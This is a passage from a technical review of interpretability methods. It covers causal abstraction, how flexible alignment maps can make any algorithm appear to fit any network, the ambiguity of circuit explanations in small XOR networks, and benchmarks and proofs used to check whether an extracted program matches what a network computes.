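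These are useful discoveries about how the networks behave, but they don't describe the networks' algorithms. The low-level variables were positions, speeds, actions and rewards rather than neurons. Researchers could use activations instead, but the high-level model would still contain only separate causes that feed directly into one outcome, so it couldn't represent a computation in which one intermediate result depends on another.

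### Summarising neurons with hidden factors

Saulus and colleagues try to learn the whole high-level model from low-level measurements, without choosing an outcome first. They assume that neurons influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors, which become the high-level variables. Some neurons determine a factor's value, which then determines the activations of later neurons.

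Suppose neurons x₁, x₂ and x₃ influence x₄, x₅ and x₆ through two factors. Z₁ depends on x₁ and x₂ and influences x₄ and x₅. Z₂ depends on x₂ and x₃ and influences x₅ and x₆. If we record only which neurons influence which, we get this connection matrix A:

| | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Let Q record which neurons feed which factors, and let R record which neurons each factor influences. Then

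A = Q ◇ Rᵀ, or Aᵢⱼ = (Qᵢ₁ AND Rⱼ₁) OR (Qᵢ₂ AND Rⱼ₂)

This is a Boolean factorisation. It replaces the multiplication and addition in ordinary matrix multiplication with AND and OR, so the connection from x₂ to x₅ counts once even though it runs through both factors.

The same matrix has other factorisations. For example, we could give x₁, x₂ and x₃ a factor each and connect each factor to whatever its neuron influences. This reproduces A exactly, but the factors are only copies of the first three neurons.

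To exclude such answers, Saulus and colleagues require every factor to have an in-anchor, which is a neuron that feeds only that factor, and an out-anchor, which is a neuron that only that factor influences. In the two-factor solution, x₁ and x₄ are the anchors of Z₁, and x₃ and x₆ are the anchors of Z₂. The copy fails because x₄, x₅ and x₆ each receive input from at least two of its three factors, so it has no out-anchors.

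The matrix shows which neurons are anchors, so nobody has to know them in advance. The row for x₂ contains every 1 in the rows for x₁ and x₃, but neither of those rows contains another row. An in-anchor's row never contains another row, and its 1s show which neurons its factor influences. The columns show the out-anchors in the same way. Neurons that aren't anchors can still feed several factors, as x₂ does, which the linear methods don't allow.

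### What the theorems guarantee

Four results connect these factors to causal abstraction. The first proves that if neurons interact through such factors, the causal model made of the factors alone is a uniform transformation of the one made of the neurons. Fixing x₁ doesn't fix Z₁, because x₂ still affects it, so the intervention map changes the rule for Z₁ instead of setting its value.

The second result, on identifiability, is that with anchors the factorisation is unique apart from the order of the factors. This determines which neurons belong to each factor but not how the factor represents its value. For example, a factor could store a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and the neurons that read it could compensate. The third result shows that if each factor is a linear function of its neurons, the possible representations differ only in scale and starting point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit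 do. If neither the functions into the factors nor those out of them are linear, any reversible relabelling of the values might fit equally well.

The fourth result links the theory to training. Better predictions of the neurons put a tighter limit on the average disagreement between the two levels, as long as small changes in the learned functions' inputs cause only limited changes in their outputs.

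Training maximises

S = average of Σⱼ log p(xⱼ | neurons that influence xⱼ through the factors)

The average covers ordinary runs and runs with interventions, and the sum leaves out any neuron that an intervention has set. Each neuron can feed a factor, receive input from it or have no link to it, and training learns these choices together with the functions. Three constraints apply:

1. No neuron may influence itself through a loop. In a layered network, the neurons that feed a factor must come from earlier layers than those it influences.
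2. Every factor must have an in-anchor and an out-anchor.
3. The number of links, divided by the number of neurons times the number of factors, must be at most 0.2.

The objective discourages the trivial answer of a constant factor, because a constant doesn't help predict neurons. The limits on factors and links discourage copying the network.

### How well does it recover known factors?

Saulus and colleagues first tested the method on artificial systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors. For each setting, they generated five random systems, trained dozens of models on each system, and kept the model that best predicted new data while meeting the constraints. Across 13 settings where at least one set of functions was linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones.

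A correlation of 0.83 can overstate how well the method separates the factors, because factors that mix the right information together also score fairly well. In six of the settings, the average correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Randomly rotating the learned factors, which keeps their information but mixes it up, lowered the averages to between 0.58 and 0.65, so the method does separate the factors, though imperfectly. Results also varied a lot between systems in the same setting. When both sets of functions were non-linear, the average correlation was 0.63. A measure that also detects non-linear relationships gave 0.70 for the smaller systems and 0.79 for the larger ones.

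In one setting with 64 variables, training without interventions gave a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.81 when the data included them. Data without interventions is easier to collect, but these artificial systems were built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so a real network may be much harder to analyse this way.

### Networks that test divisibility by six

Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. Each had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and was almost always right. A person would check whether the last digit is even and the digits sum to a multiple of 3. The researchers recorded all 96 activations on 200,000 ordinary runs. They also collected 48,000 runs in which they replaced one neuron's activation with a value it had taken on another input. They then fitted models with three factors and compared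 the factors with properties of the input number.

The overall dependence score, which runs from 0 to 1 and detects non-linear relationships, was 0.72 for the expected properties and 0.07 for divisibility by 5, 7 and 11, which served as controls. The scores for individual properties are more informative:

| Property | Best correlation with a factor | Best dependence score |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
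| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Even the three highest dependence scores average 0.58, so it's unclear how the overall score could be 0.72. The method clearly found whether the number is even. It found much less about divisibility by 3, and the sum of the digits scored barely higher than the best control.

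The measured score of 0.32 for divisibility by 3 may not reflect a separate step in the computation. Every number divisible by 6 is also divisible by 3, and the two properties have a correlation of 0.63 across all numbers. A factor that partly reflects the network's final answer, with a dependence score of 0.55, would therefore score about 0.35 for divisibility by 3 without representing that property separately.

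Saulus and colleagues point out that a low score could mean that the network uses another strategy, perhaps a shortcut that works only for numbers below one million. That is possible, but it makes the experiment hard to interpret, because a match counts as support for the method while a mismatch can be explained by an unexpected algorithm. Researchers therefore need another way to check whether the factors are right.

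The theorems can't settle this either, because they assume a structure that these networks don't have. Every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The only anchored factorisation of the resulting connection matrix has two factors, one for all the connections between the first and second layers and one for all those between the second and third. It needs 128 links, but the sparsity limit for a model with three factors is 57. The learned factors are therefore at best a simplified summary of the strongest influences, which could still be useful, but the proof of uniqueness doesn't apply to it.

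The researchers also partly decided the number of factors in advance. They tried only two or three, and their theory assumes that the true number is known. They leave open what happens when the chosen number is wrong, which matters because nobody knows the right number for an unfamiliar network.

Most importantly, nobody tested whether changing a factor changes the network's answer as the high-level model predicts. The researchers intervened on single neurons to collect training data, but they left that test for future work. For example, one could run the network on 9, which is divisible by 3 but odd, while setting the evenness factor to its value for 8. If the network uses this factor as expected, its answer should change from "not divisible by 6" to "divisible by 6".

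This test would also require choosing which combination of activations to set, because several neurons can feed the factor and many combinations of their activations give it the same value. If those combinations affect the answer differently, "make the number even" is as ambiguous as "raise total cholesterol".

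## When can a flexible alignment map make any algorithm fit any network?

A search that learns a causal model and its alignment map together must limit the map's form. Geiger and colleagues describe a faulty equality circuit that shows why. The circuit records whether the left pair is equal but never uses the record.

We can describe the same circuit with different variables. Keep the record, but replace the answer with a variable E that says whether the record and the answer are equal. This loses nothing, because the record and E together determine the answer. Now swap the record while holding E fixed, with the same base and source as in the original example:

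| | Record: left pair equal | E: record equals answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A, A, B, C) | true | false | false |
| Source (A, B, C, C) | false | true | false |
| Source's record, base's E | false | false | true |

The answer must change to true, as the model with both equalities predicts. Every swap works in these coordinates, so the IIA rises from 0.5 to 1.00, although the circuit is the same. The translation between the two descriptions performs the comparison that produces the right output. Geiger and colleagues explain that in the original circuit, this swap means fixing the record and also rewriting the rule that computes the answer.

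### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that something similar is possible almost everywhere. If the alignment map can apply any invertible function to each layer, then every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem covers interchange interventions, the kind that researchers normally use, and makes five assumptions:

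1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends.
2. No two inputs give the same hidden state in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has a hidden state that makes the network clearly prefer it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

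The proof builds the map directly. Suppose the task is to compute a AND b for two bits, with the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) numbered 1 to 4 in that order. In a layer with two hidden neurons, the map replaces the hidden state for input n with the coordinates (n, n). Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so a lookup table can convert the first coordinate into the value of any variable of any algorithm.

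A swap takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base, which gives a pair such as (4, 2) that never occurs in an ordinary run. The pair identifies both inputs, and therefore the output that the algorithm predicts for the swap. The map then has to turn the pair back into a hidden state, and it can use any spare one that makes the network give the predicted output. There is always a spare one, because a whole region of hidden states produces each output, and a region contains more states than a list of inputs can use.

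One algorithm for AND stores a, then computes a AND b. Another stores whether a = b, then answers true if they are equal and a is 1.

| Source | Base | Coordinates after the swap | Prediction, storing a | Prediction, storing whether a = b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 2) | true | false |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (4, 3) | false | true |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 4) | false | false |

The algorithms give different answers for the first two swaps, yet both reach an IIA of 1.00 on the same network. This is possible because their maps differ in which hidden states they assign to (4, 2) and (4, 3). The network contributes only a way to produce each answer.

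Some of the assumptions are doubtful for real networks. Text and digital images satisfy the first, but the equality task uses decimals, which satisfy it only because computers store them with limited precision. Layers that replace negative numbers with zero can violate the second by turning two different inputs into the same values. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost never merge inputs in this way, if their numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, where some tokens may never be the top choice, although this seems rare in practice.

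The fifth is the least realistic, since most networks make some mistakes, but those mistakes do little to stop a flexible map from making any algorithm fit. When the base and source are the same input, no map can change the output, so the network's mistakes lower its IIA on those swaps, but they are a tiny share of all swaps.

### Maps that people can actually train

Gradient descent may fail to find a map even when one is proven to exist. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map on the equality task: groups of whole neurons, the rotations that distributed alignment search (DAS) uses, and reversible neural networks, which can bend the space of hidden states as well as rotate it. The network they studied had three layers of 16 neurons.

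When the map was a rotation, the IIA for the model with both equalities fell sharply in the third layer, as it had in Geiger and colleagues' experiments. The IIA was nearly perfect in every layer when the map was a ten-layer reversible network. Traces of the separate equalities evidently survive in the third layer, and a powerful map can recover them whether or not the network uses them there.

The most complex maps also exceeded 80% IIA on networks with random weights, in the best of five runs. The theorem doesn't cover these networks because they can't do the task. The maps probably scored this high because every test swapped at least one variable, so the map could supply the missing computation each time.

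Sutter and colleagues also tested four Pythia language models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, on sentences like the "Mary and John" example. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. They scored only the choice between the two names, so guessing would give 50%.

Only the two largest of the four models learned this task, yet non-linear maps reached near-perfect IIA on all four with random weights. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of small models bunch together late in training, which makes the information in them harder to reach.

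The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the earliest. With rotations, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

A low score may also only mean that the map needed more training. For one untrained model, the map made no progress between about 4,000 and 6,000 training steps, then improved suddenly. Someone who had stopped at step 5,000 would have reported that the algorithm didn't fit.

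### The algorithm that stayed near 50%

One algorithm for the equality task did not fit the network with any kind of map. It stores only the first object and does everything else in the last step, and its IIA stayed around 50%. This seems to contradict the theorem, so Sutter and colleagues looked for an assumption that the network violated.

Among 1,280,000 inputs, no two gave the same hidden state, so the network had not completely discarded the objects' identities. But it encoded them in very small differences. In the third layer, the closest hidden states with the same values for both equalities were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for states with different values. For the raw inputs, the two distances differed only by a factor of two.

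Their explanation is that the map was too small to pick out such fine differences. When they trained it on only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% on those swaps. With 1,280,000, it never got above 55%, even on its training data. A perfect map may well exist, but this one couldn't represent it.

The non-linear map rejected an algorithm that the network probably doesn't use, but only because of the map's size, which nobody had chosen for that purpose. I would not read this as a success for non-linear maps.

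### What this does to an automatic search

The clearest warning comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen themselves. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is true if the middle pair is equal and at least one of the outer pairs is too. One algorithm, And-Or-And, checks "first and middle" and "middle and last", then joins the results with OR. The other, And-Or, checks "first or last" and combines that with the middle pair. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use each algorithm in its second layer, by adjusting its weights until swaps gave the predicted outputs. They then fitted maps for both algorithms to both networks:

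| Algorithm the network uses | Rotation, right algorithm | Rotation, wrong algorithm | Non-linear map, right algorithm | Non-linear map, wrong algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | about 1.00 | almost the same |
| And-Or | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, whereas the non-linear maps could not tell the two apart.

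A search over causal models can't use IIA to choose between them if every candidate can reach a perfect IIA. The choice then depends on the other terms in the score. With a penalty on length, the search would return the shortest algorithm for the task for every network that solves it, so Clock and Pizza networks would get identical explanations. In practice, maps have limited capacity, so the scores would differ a little, but the differences would partly reflect how easily a map can learn each algorithm.

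### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. This rules out the theorem's construction, because a linear map can't send each mixed pair of coordinates to an arbitrarily chosen point. One reason to expect linear encodings is that later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear function can read. Geiger and colleagues list successes with linear methods in arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment and syntax, among other areas.

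But a linear search will miss any variable that a network encodes nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, studied by Csordás and colleagues (2024), that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position. If the same symbol appears twice, the vectors for both copies lie along one line, so no rotation can give them separate coordinates.

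Other cases are less clear. Li and colleagues (2023) found a non-linear representation of the board in a network trained on the game Othello, but Nanda and colleagues then found a linear one by describing each piece as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Sutter and colleagues count these as evidence against linearity, whereas Geiger and colleagues call such features linear but multidimensional. The second description is more useful for DAS, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains a circle, and DAS can then swap the whole plane. As of August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model with a definitely non-linear causal variable.

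Restricting the map to be linear doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can join any direction that separates the inputs into two tight groups with any direction that controls the output. They used the "carry" signal in Llama to change sums by amounts other than 10, which no ordinary method of addition requires. In another test, they made a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) control whether the model treated the sentence as positive or negative.

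### Charging for complexity

Researchers could penalise complicated non-linear maps instead of banning all non-linear maps. This would easily exclude the map in the proof, which needs an entry for every mixed pair of inputs. For the equality task with three kinds of object, that is 6,480 entries for a single variable.

A map that computes the algorithm is much harder to exclude than one that stores its results. Shorter algorithms are easier to build into the map without detection, and most searches select for short algorithms.

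Researchers could also reach three different conclusions about the same networks, depending on how complex an alignment map they allow. Sutter and colleagues tested And-Or-And and And-Or on networks that had not been trained to use either algorithm. With rotations, And-Or had the higher IIA, especially in later layers. With small non-linear maps, And-Or-And had near-perfect scores, but And-Or never fully matched the second layer. With the largest maps, both algorithms matched almost perfectly.

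Interpretability researchers have had a similar argument about probes. A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's hidden states. A probe that is too simple can miss information in the hidden states, while one that is too powerful can learn the property on its own, so that its success is weak evidence about the network. Sutter and colleagues list several proposed solutions, none of which settled the dispute. Hewitt and Liang (2019) controlled for how much a probe can memorise, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) reported accuracy and complexity together, and Voita and Titov (2020) measured description length.

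A trained alignment map can make an intervention even less reliable than a probe as evidence of what a network computes. Interventions are meant to test whether the network uses the information a probe finds. But a probe only reads hidden states, while the map also writes new ones, so it can both compute the right answer and make the network output it.

### Untrained networks and unfamiliar inputs

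Another safeguard is to run the same search on a network with random weights. If the algorithm fits that network equally well, the fit on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. This check would have shown that the near-perfect Pythia results were not such evidence.

A random network isn't always a fair comparison, though. It tends to preserve all the information in its input, while training can compress whatever the task doesn't need, so it may be easier to fit an algorithm to the untrained network, as with the two smallest Pythia models. The comparison also can't be used to choose between two algorithms for a network that has learned the task, since both may fit that network better than they fit the random one.

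Testing a map on unfamiliar inputs is more promising. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the sentences used to train the map. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained model with 410 million parameters. It still worked perfectly on the trained model, where rotations also did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned how to handle particular names.

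The equality experiments show that testing on unfamiliar inputs has limits. Objects in that task are lists of four random decimals, so nearly every test object was new to the map. The maps still exceeded 80% on random networks and matched the wrong algorithm on the three-pair task. Unfamiliar inputs can reveal that a map has memorised its examples, but not that it has learned a general way to compute the answer. Researchers also have to decide which inputs count as unfamiliar, and a test with new names doesn't cover new sentence structures.

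### Rules about how information is encoded

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks encode information. They lean towards linear encodings in the Pythia experiments, because the rotations' IIA followed the model's accuracy, but say they can't justify this formally. Geiger and colleagues also treat whether a network implements an algorithm as dependent on the chosen class of maps. They argue that we should choose the class based on what we want from an explanation, particularly whether it helps predict behaviour in new situations.

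Several papers from 2026 propose stricter definitions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires linear maps that never lengthen a vector. The proof in *Parasite Features* joins its two directions by magnifying a tiny difference until it controls the output, and a limit on lengthening makes that harder. But such a limit still allows rotations, which can produce false matches.

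*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under every matching intervention without anyone knowing where the network represents each variable. Requiring a separate block of the network for each variable doesn't solve this if the map can first change the network's coordinates freely, because the map in the theorem also gives every variable its own coordinate.

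Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, go further and require each rule in the causal model to correspond to a particular part of the network's computation. The faulty equality circuit, for example, fails this condition because no part of it computes the answer from the two equalities. They leave open how often typical examples meet the condition. The condition may also need a limit on redrawing coordinates.

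*Parasite Features* offers a more practical check for variables with two values. Sutter and colleagues moved a model's hidden state to many points across the two dimensions their map had found, and recorded the output at each point. For a genuine feature, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the hidden states for each group of sentences already lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. For the false matches, the hidden states for both groups lay in a region where the output stayed the same, and the direction that separated the groups was at right angles to the one that changed the output. A right angle suggests a false match but doesn't prove one. The check is still useful because it shows where the hidden states lie before any intervention, which IIA does not measure.

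## How can one tell whether an extracted program is the one the network runs?

Several explanations of one network can pass the same tests, even when the alignment maps are very simple. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts these explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes the XOR of two bits.

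They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept each remaining circuit that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that fits its activations. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 valid sets of labels each. They also started from two formulas for XOR and searched the network for groups of neurons that match the formulas' intermediate variables with an IIA of 1. They found 159 such matches, including some for each formula.

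As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

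One circuit with 24 valid sets of labels shows where some of this ambiguity comes from. In half of the sets, one neuron is a NAND gate (0 only when both inputs are 1) and its neighbour is a NOR gate (1 only when both inputs are 0). In the other half, the labels are swapped. Both labels fit because each neuron has three levels of activation, for inputs with no 1s, one 1 or two 1s. Separating the level for two 1s from the other levels gives NAND, and separating the level for no 1s gives NOR. A variable with three values would avoid this choice, but the hypothesis space allowed only 0 and 1.

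The swaps were also an easy test, because they gave a search that tries every group of neurons few chances to fail. XOR has four inputs, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source, and in four of those the two are identical.

Larger networks may have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. Each circuit still works when the earlier layers are kept whole, so the full network has at least that many. But small networks trained to compute up to four logic gates at once had fewer explanations than those trained to compute one. Networks that make fuller use of their neurons may have fewer alternative explanations.

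### Differences that don't matter

In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas of limited depth. Only four matched perfectly, so the swaps did reject most candidates. Two of the survivors were

(NOT (A AND B)) AND (A OR B)

NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))

The two programs each compute whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is. They differ only in where they put the NOTs, so either is equally useful for understanding the network.

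A reasonable rule is that two explanations conflict if they predict different results for some experiment on the network. The Clock and the Pizza conflict because the two algorithms predict different errors. Explanations don't conflict if they differ only in naming or scale, for example in whether a running total is stored as is or multiplied by −3.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so the paper estimates equivalence from samples, without needing to know either interpretation.

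To compare two networks, the method makes variants of each by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then asks whether a network's internal states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where "close" means that a linear map can turn one set of states into the other with little error. If both networks use the same interpretation, each answer should come up about half the time. With p₁ and p₂ as the shares of comparisons in which each network is closer to its own variant, the score is

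congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

Two shares of 0.5 give a perfect score of 1, and two shares of 1 give 0. One flaw in the formula is that shares of 1 and 0 also give a score of 1. This could happen if one network's variants are all very similar and the other's are widely spread.

The researchers tested the method on six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, and trained 100 networks to follow each program. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two rely on counting. Networks trained on the same program had high congruity. Networks trained on different sorting programs had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with networks trained on the counting programs, so congruity also reflected whether the programs used similar methods.

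Training new networks to follow an extracted program and testing whether the original network is congruent with them could be a useful check on the program. But the definition of congruence depends on which alignment maps are allowed. If any map is allowed, almost any two algorithms for a task become equivalent, for the same reason that a flexible map can fit any algorithm to a network.

### What outputs can rule out

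Agreement on ordinary inputs is the weakest test of a program. It rules out programs that are often wrong, but random samples can miss rare failures. When Lee and colleagues ran one of their counting networks on all 335,922 possible inputs, it failed on 42, each with one value repeated six or seven times. A random sample from that set would need about 24,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including even one failure. The same arithmetic applies to rare disagreements between a program and a network.

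A program can also have a high match accuracy mostly because it and the network both solve the same task. If a network is right on 95% of inputs, any correct program for the task will match it on those inputs, however the network works. The inputs that the network gets wrong are much more informative, because few programs will make the same mistakes. Researchers should therefore report match accuracy separately for those inputs.

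Huang and colleagues call a program "causally faithful" if its match accuracy is at least 90%. "Causally" refers to the pruning that produces the program, but the 90% test compares only outputs. Passing the test shows that the parts left after pruning are enough to produce the behaviour, which was also true of all 85 XOR circuits. Still, different circuits can share an algorithm, as Huang and colleagues found when they repeated their training runs.

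Longer and more unusual inputs are a harder test because they can expose lookup tables, length limits and rules that hold only for well-formed strings. The two-rule bracket grammar, for example, failed once the learner tried unbalanced strings. The program has to match the network on these inputs too, even where the network gives wrong answers.

When two programs always give the same answers, such as the arithmetic and copying methods for finding the larger of two numbers, only the network's internal states can show which one it runs.

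### Swaps inside and outside the proposed model

Interchange interventions can tell those two methods apart, provided that the alignment map isn't itself performing the computation attributed to the network. But the usual version swaps only the parts of the network that stand for a high-level variable. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that other parts may affect the output without the test detecting it.

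They give the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2 in a single internal part. A simple version of it has three parts, A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = x, and outputs A + B − C. The high-level model mentions only A. Take x = 1 as the base and x = 4 as the source:

| Part swapped | Network's output | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
| A | 14 + 1 − 1 = 14 | 14 |
| B | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 5 |
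| C | 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 | 5 |

Swapping A always gives the predicted result, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1. But B and C also affect the output, and they cancel only when they come from the same input. A stricter test also swaps the parts that the extracted model leaves out and requires the output to stay the same.

Even this test's result depends on the kind of intervention. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing parts outside the model with their average values didn't change the outputs of their strictly trained networks, but setting those parts to zero changed some outputs. If a part always produces the same value, swapping its value between inputs has no effect, even though later parts may rely on it. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not fully describe the networks, but note that many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable.

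### Putting the program in the network's place

Replacing a component with its extracted program tests whether the rest of the network still works with the program's output. This can reject a program that looks accurate on average but gets details wrong that later layers depend on. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) suggests replacing parts of a network with parts compiled from readable code to measure how well people understand the network.

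The result means little unless researchers also measure the damage from deleting the component. If deleting the component adds damage D and replacing it with the program adds damage R, the program restores a share 1 − R/D of what the component contributes. For the single Qwen layer that researchers replaced with formulas, that share is 1 − 0.44/0.57, or 23%. When deletion does almost no damage, as with many of the attention heads replaced by Python programs, R/D is close to 0/0 and the test can't provide evidence for any program.

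As a control, replacing a component with a wrong program shows whether the network is sensitive to what the replacement does. An absurd program can harm the network's performance just by disturbing an idle component. A close rival to the extracted program is much more informative, since the question is usually which of two plausible programs is right.

Replacing a component with a program tests only the component's inputs and outputs, so it can't reveal the steps inside. A program that copies the larger of two numbers could replace a component that finds it by arithmetic without changing any output. Researchers still need swaps inside the component to support a claim about its intermediate steps, but replacement with good controls is better evidence for what the component contributes to the whole network.

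### Networks with a planted answer

Researchers can also test an extraction method on networks whose programs they already know. Tracr, a compiler built by Lindner and colleagues, produces such networks by turning RASP code into transformer weights. It represents the program's operations as a graph and works out which values each variable can take. It then builds MLPs and attention heads to carry out the operations, arranges them in layers and gives each variable its own slots in the list of numbers that the layers share.

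One of their programs computes what share of the tokens so far are x. An MLP marks each x with a 1, and a head then averages the marks:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled transformer uses 14 numbers per token. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the share.

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, and their variables never overlap. An extraction method could succeed on them by exploiting this, so Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar". This concern applies to the decompiler that Thurnherr and Riesen trained, which recovered most of the planted programs but was given only compiled weights.

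Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing their variables into fewer numbers. The network that computes the share of x's worked just as well with six numbers per token as with 14. A compressed sorting network kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's. The compiled version had a separate slot for each position a token could move to, whereas the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. This change of encoding meant that the researchers could no longer assume the compressed network ran the program they had compiled.

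InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained, each to follow a known program. The training rewards correct answers, correct results when someone swaps a part that the program uses, and unchanged answers when someone swaps any other part. It continues until the network passes all of these tests on every validation example. Without the reward for unchanged answers, networks passed the swap tests on the parts the program uses, but other parts still affected their answers. In one example they show, the resulting weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

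This kind of training doesn't always work. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tried it on 30 more programs, and only eight of the networks passed their check.

Most methods tested on InterpBench look for the connections in the planted circuit rather than write a program. The usual score is the chance that a method ranks a random real connection above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Tan, Maynard and colleagues trained a network on circuits with known answers and applied it to 16 new cases, where its median score was 0.946. A method they adapted to each case separately scored 0.950. Even scores this high can leave many false connections in the circuit. With 10 real connections and 490 false ones, a score of 0.946 means a real connection ranks below about 26 false ones on average.

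Results for descriptions of the computation are more mixed. Language-model agents usually named a component's role correctly but were less accurate about the details. Rotations identified the algorithm planted in the And-Or and And-Or-And networks, but non-linear maps could not, and they gave a wrong algorithm a perfect score.

Passing a planted test is encouraging but doesn't guarantee success on large models. InterpBench's networks are tiny, and each performs one task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails even on these networks can't be trusted on a large language model. I think that's slightly too strong, because a method that relies on gradients might do better on an ordinary network. InterpBench's networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because training had pushed every test to 100%, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that this hurt some gradient-based methods.

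Marking an extracted program against the one a network was trained to follow is also a problem, because the network may pass every test for another program too, as the XOR networks did. A method that returns the second program would lose marks for an answer that the available tests can't rule out.

### What a proof covers

A formal proof can cover every input in a stated set, including those nobody would think to test. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to verify the binary adder that MIPS extracted. They translated the Python program into Dafny, added statements about what should hold at each step, and had Dafny prove that the output equals the sum.

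The paper describes the result as covering any binary numbers, but its code requires inputs of exactly ten bits. Ten output bits can't hold every sum, so the proof covers only the lowest ten bits of each sum.

A proof for every length is possible with the same program. After i steps, let S be the sum of the parts of the two numbers read so far, R the number formed by the output bits, and c the carry. The claim is

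S = R + 2ⁱc

The claim holds at the start, when everything is zero. At each step, the two new bits plus the old carry equal the new output bit plus twice the new carry, which a person can check in all eight cases. So if the claim holds after i steps, it also holds after i + 1.

Neither proof refers to the network's weights or activations, so both would be just as valid if a person had written the adder, or if MIPS had extracted it from a network that makes mistakes. Only a set of tests and the rounding of hidden states to bits connect the program to the network. MIPS tested its networks on batches of 65,536 examples, but there are 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit numbers. Running the network on all of them would show whether it adds ten-bit numbers correctly, but not how it adds them or what it does with longer numbers.

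A proof about the network would have to start from its weights. The adder program has four states, since the output bit and the carry can each be 0 or 1. For each state, the prover would need to define a region of hidden states around the matching cluster and show three things:

1. The network starts in the region for "output 0, carry 0".
2. From every point in a region, each of the four possible input pairs leads to a point in the region for the program's next state. That makes 16 cases.
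3. Every point in a region produces the program's output.

A proof that the network's hidden states always move to the regions matching the program's states would show that the two agree on inputs of every length. The tight clusters in the adder network's hidden states make such a proof plausible. But hidden states between the recorded ones could still move into the wrong region, as in Kolen's example of nearby states that separate after many steps. The proof would also have to allow for the computer's rounding errors.

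This proof would establish the four states and the transitions between them, but it wouldn't show that the network has a separate carry variable, because MIPS chose the labels on those states to make the program short. To show that the carry is separate, the prover would also need to change the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds it, without changing the output bit, and show that the network always continues as the program predicts.

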